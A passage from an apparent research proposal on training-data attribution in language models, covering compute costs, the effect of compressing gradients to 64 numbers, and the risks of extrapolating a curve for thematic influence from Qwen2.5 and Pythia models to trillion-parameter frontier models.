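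For comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, and estimate that repeating their reported experiments would take about 730. They found that the eigenvalue correction, which requires another pass through the data, didn't clearly improve the results, so K-FAC might be enough.

The Qwen2.5 scores, the Pythia scans and twenty small retraining runs would cost roughly $3,600, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The human ratings could easily cost more. Rating ten passages for each of 200 queries on eight models would take one person about 270 hours, at a minute for each of the 16,000 passages.

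The low compute requirement depends on compression. Liu and colleagues reduced both the activations and the error signals in each layer to 64 numbers. Without this compression, Quirke and colleagues' software processed only 0.5 sequences per second on the 7-billion-parameter model in the same tests. At that speed, scanning 10 million sequences would take about 22,000 GPU-hours.

Using the same compressed length for every model size is risky because it discards more from larger models. The smallest Qwen model represents each token with 896 numbers and the largest with 8,192, so a compressed length of 64 is 7 per cent of the original length for the smallest model and less than 1 per cent for the largest. If thematic influence is spread over many directions and the influence of shared wording over few, compression could hide part of a real trend. Researchers should recalculate the four groups'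 scores with several compressed lengths at each model size, which is practical because there are few texts.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

The largest model in a published comparison of influential texts across model sizes is still the 52-billion-parameter one from 2023. Researchers have since run attribution software on larger models. *LoRIF* (2026) scored training texts for Apertus-70B and tested the top-scoring ones by training the model on them for one more step. Liu and colleagues' 110-billion-parameter run tested only speed and memory. Neither study tested whether influence becomes more thematic with model size.

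OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders can't place those models on a curve. Even a published count can be ambiguous. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. On the bounded curve from the invented example, the theme share would be 0.97 if it depends on total parameters and 0.71 if it depends only on active ones.

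The shape of the curve also matters. Each of these curves passes exactly through the two invented points:

| Curve | Share at 7 billion | Share at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| Bounded curve with a ceiling of 1 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Bounded curve with a ceiling of 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A ceiling below 1 is plausible, because some tasks, such as completing a quotation, always depend on exact wording. The curves' predictions for 7 billion parameters differ by up to 0.11, so measurements within the range already studied could help identify the right curve. Assuming a ceiling can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. With a ceiling of 1, the curve is nearly flat at 1 trillion parameters, so even a large error in the slope barely changes the predicted share.

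Researchers should test the curve on models they can measure before extrapolating to frontier models. They could fit it to Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters and predict the theme shares at 32 and 72 billion. If these predictions failed, there would be little reason to trust the curve at a trillion parameters. If they succeeded, they would support a forecast for somewhat larger models of the same design, but a trillion parameters is 14 times the size of the largest model in that test, and frontier models also differ in training text, architecture and post-training.

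Developers could avoid extrapolation by scoring the same texts on their own models. They could publish the wording and theme effects without revealing parameter counts. If they tested several sizes of one family, they would only need to give the order of the sizes to show whether the theme share rises with size.
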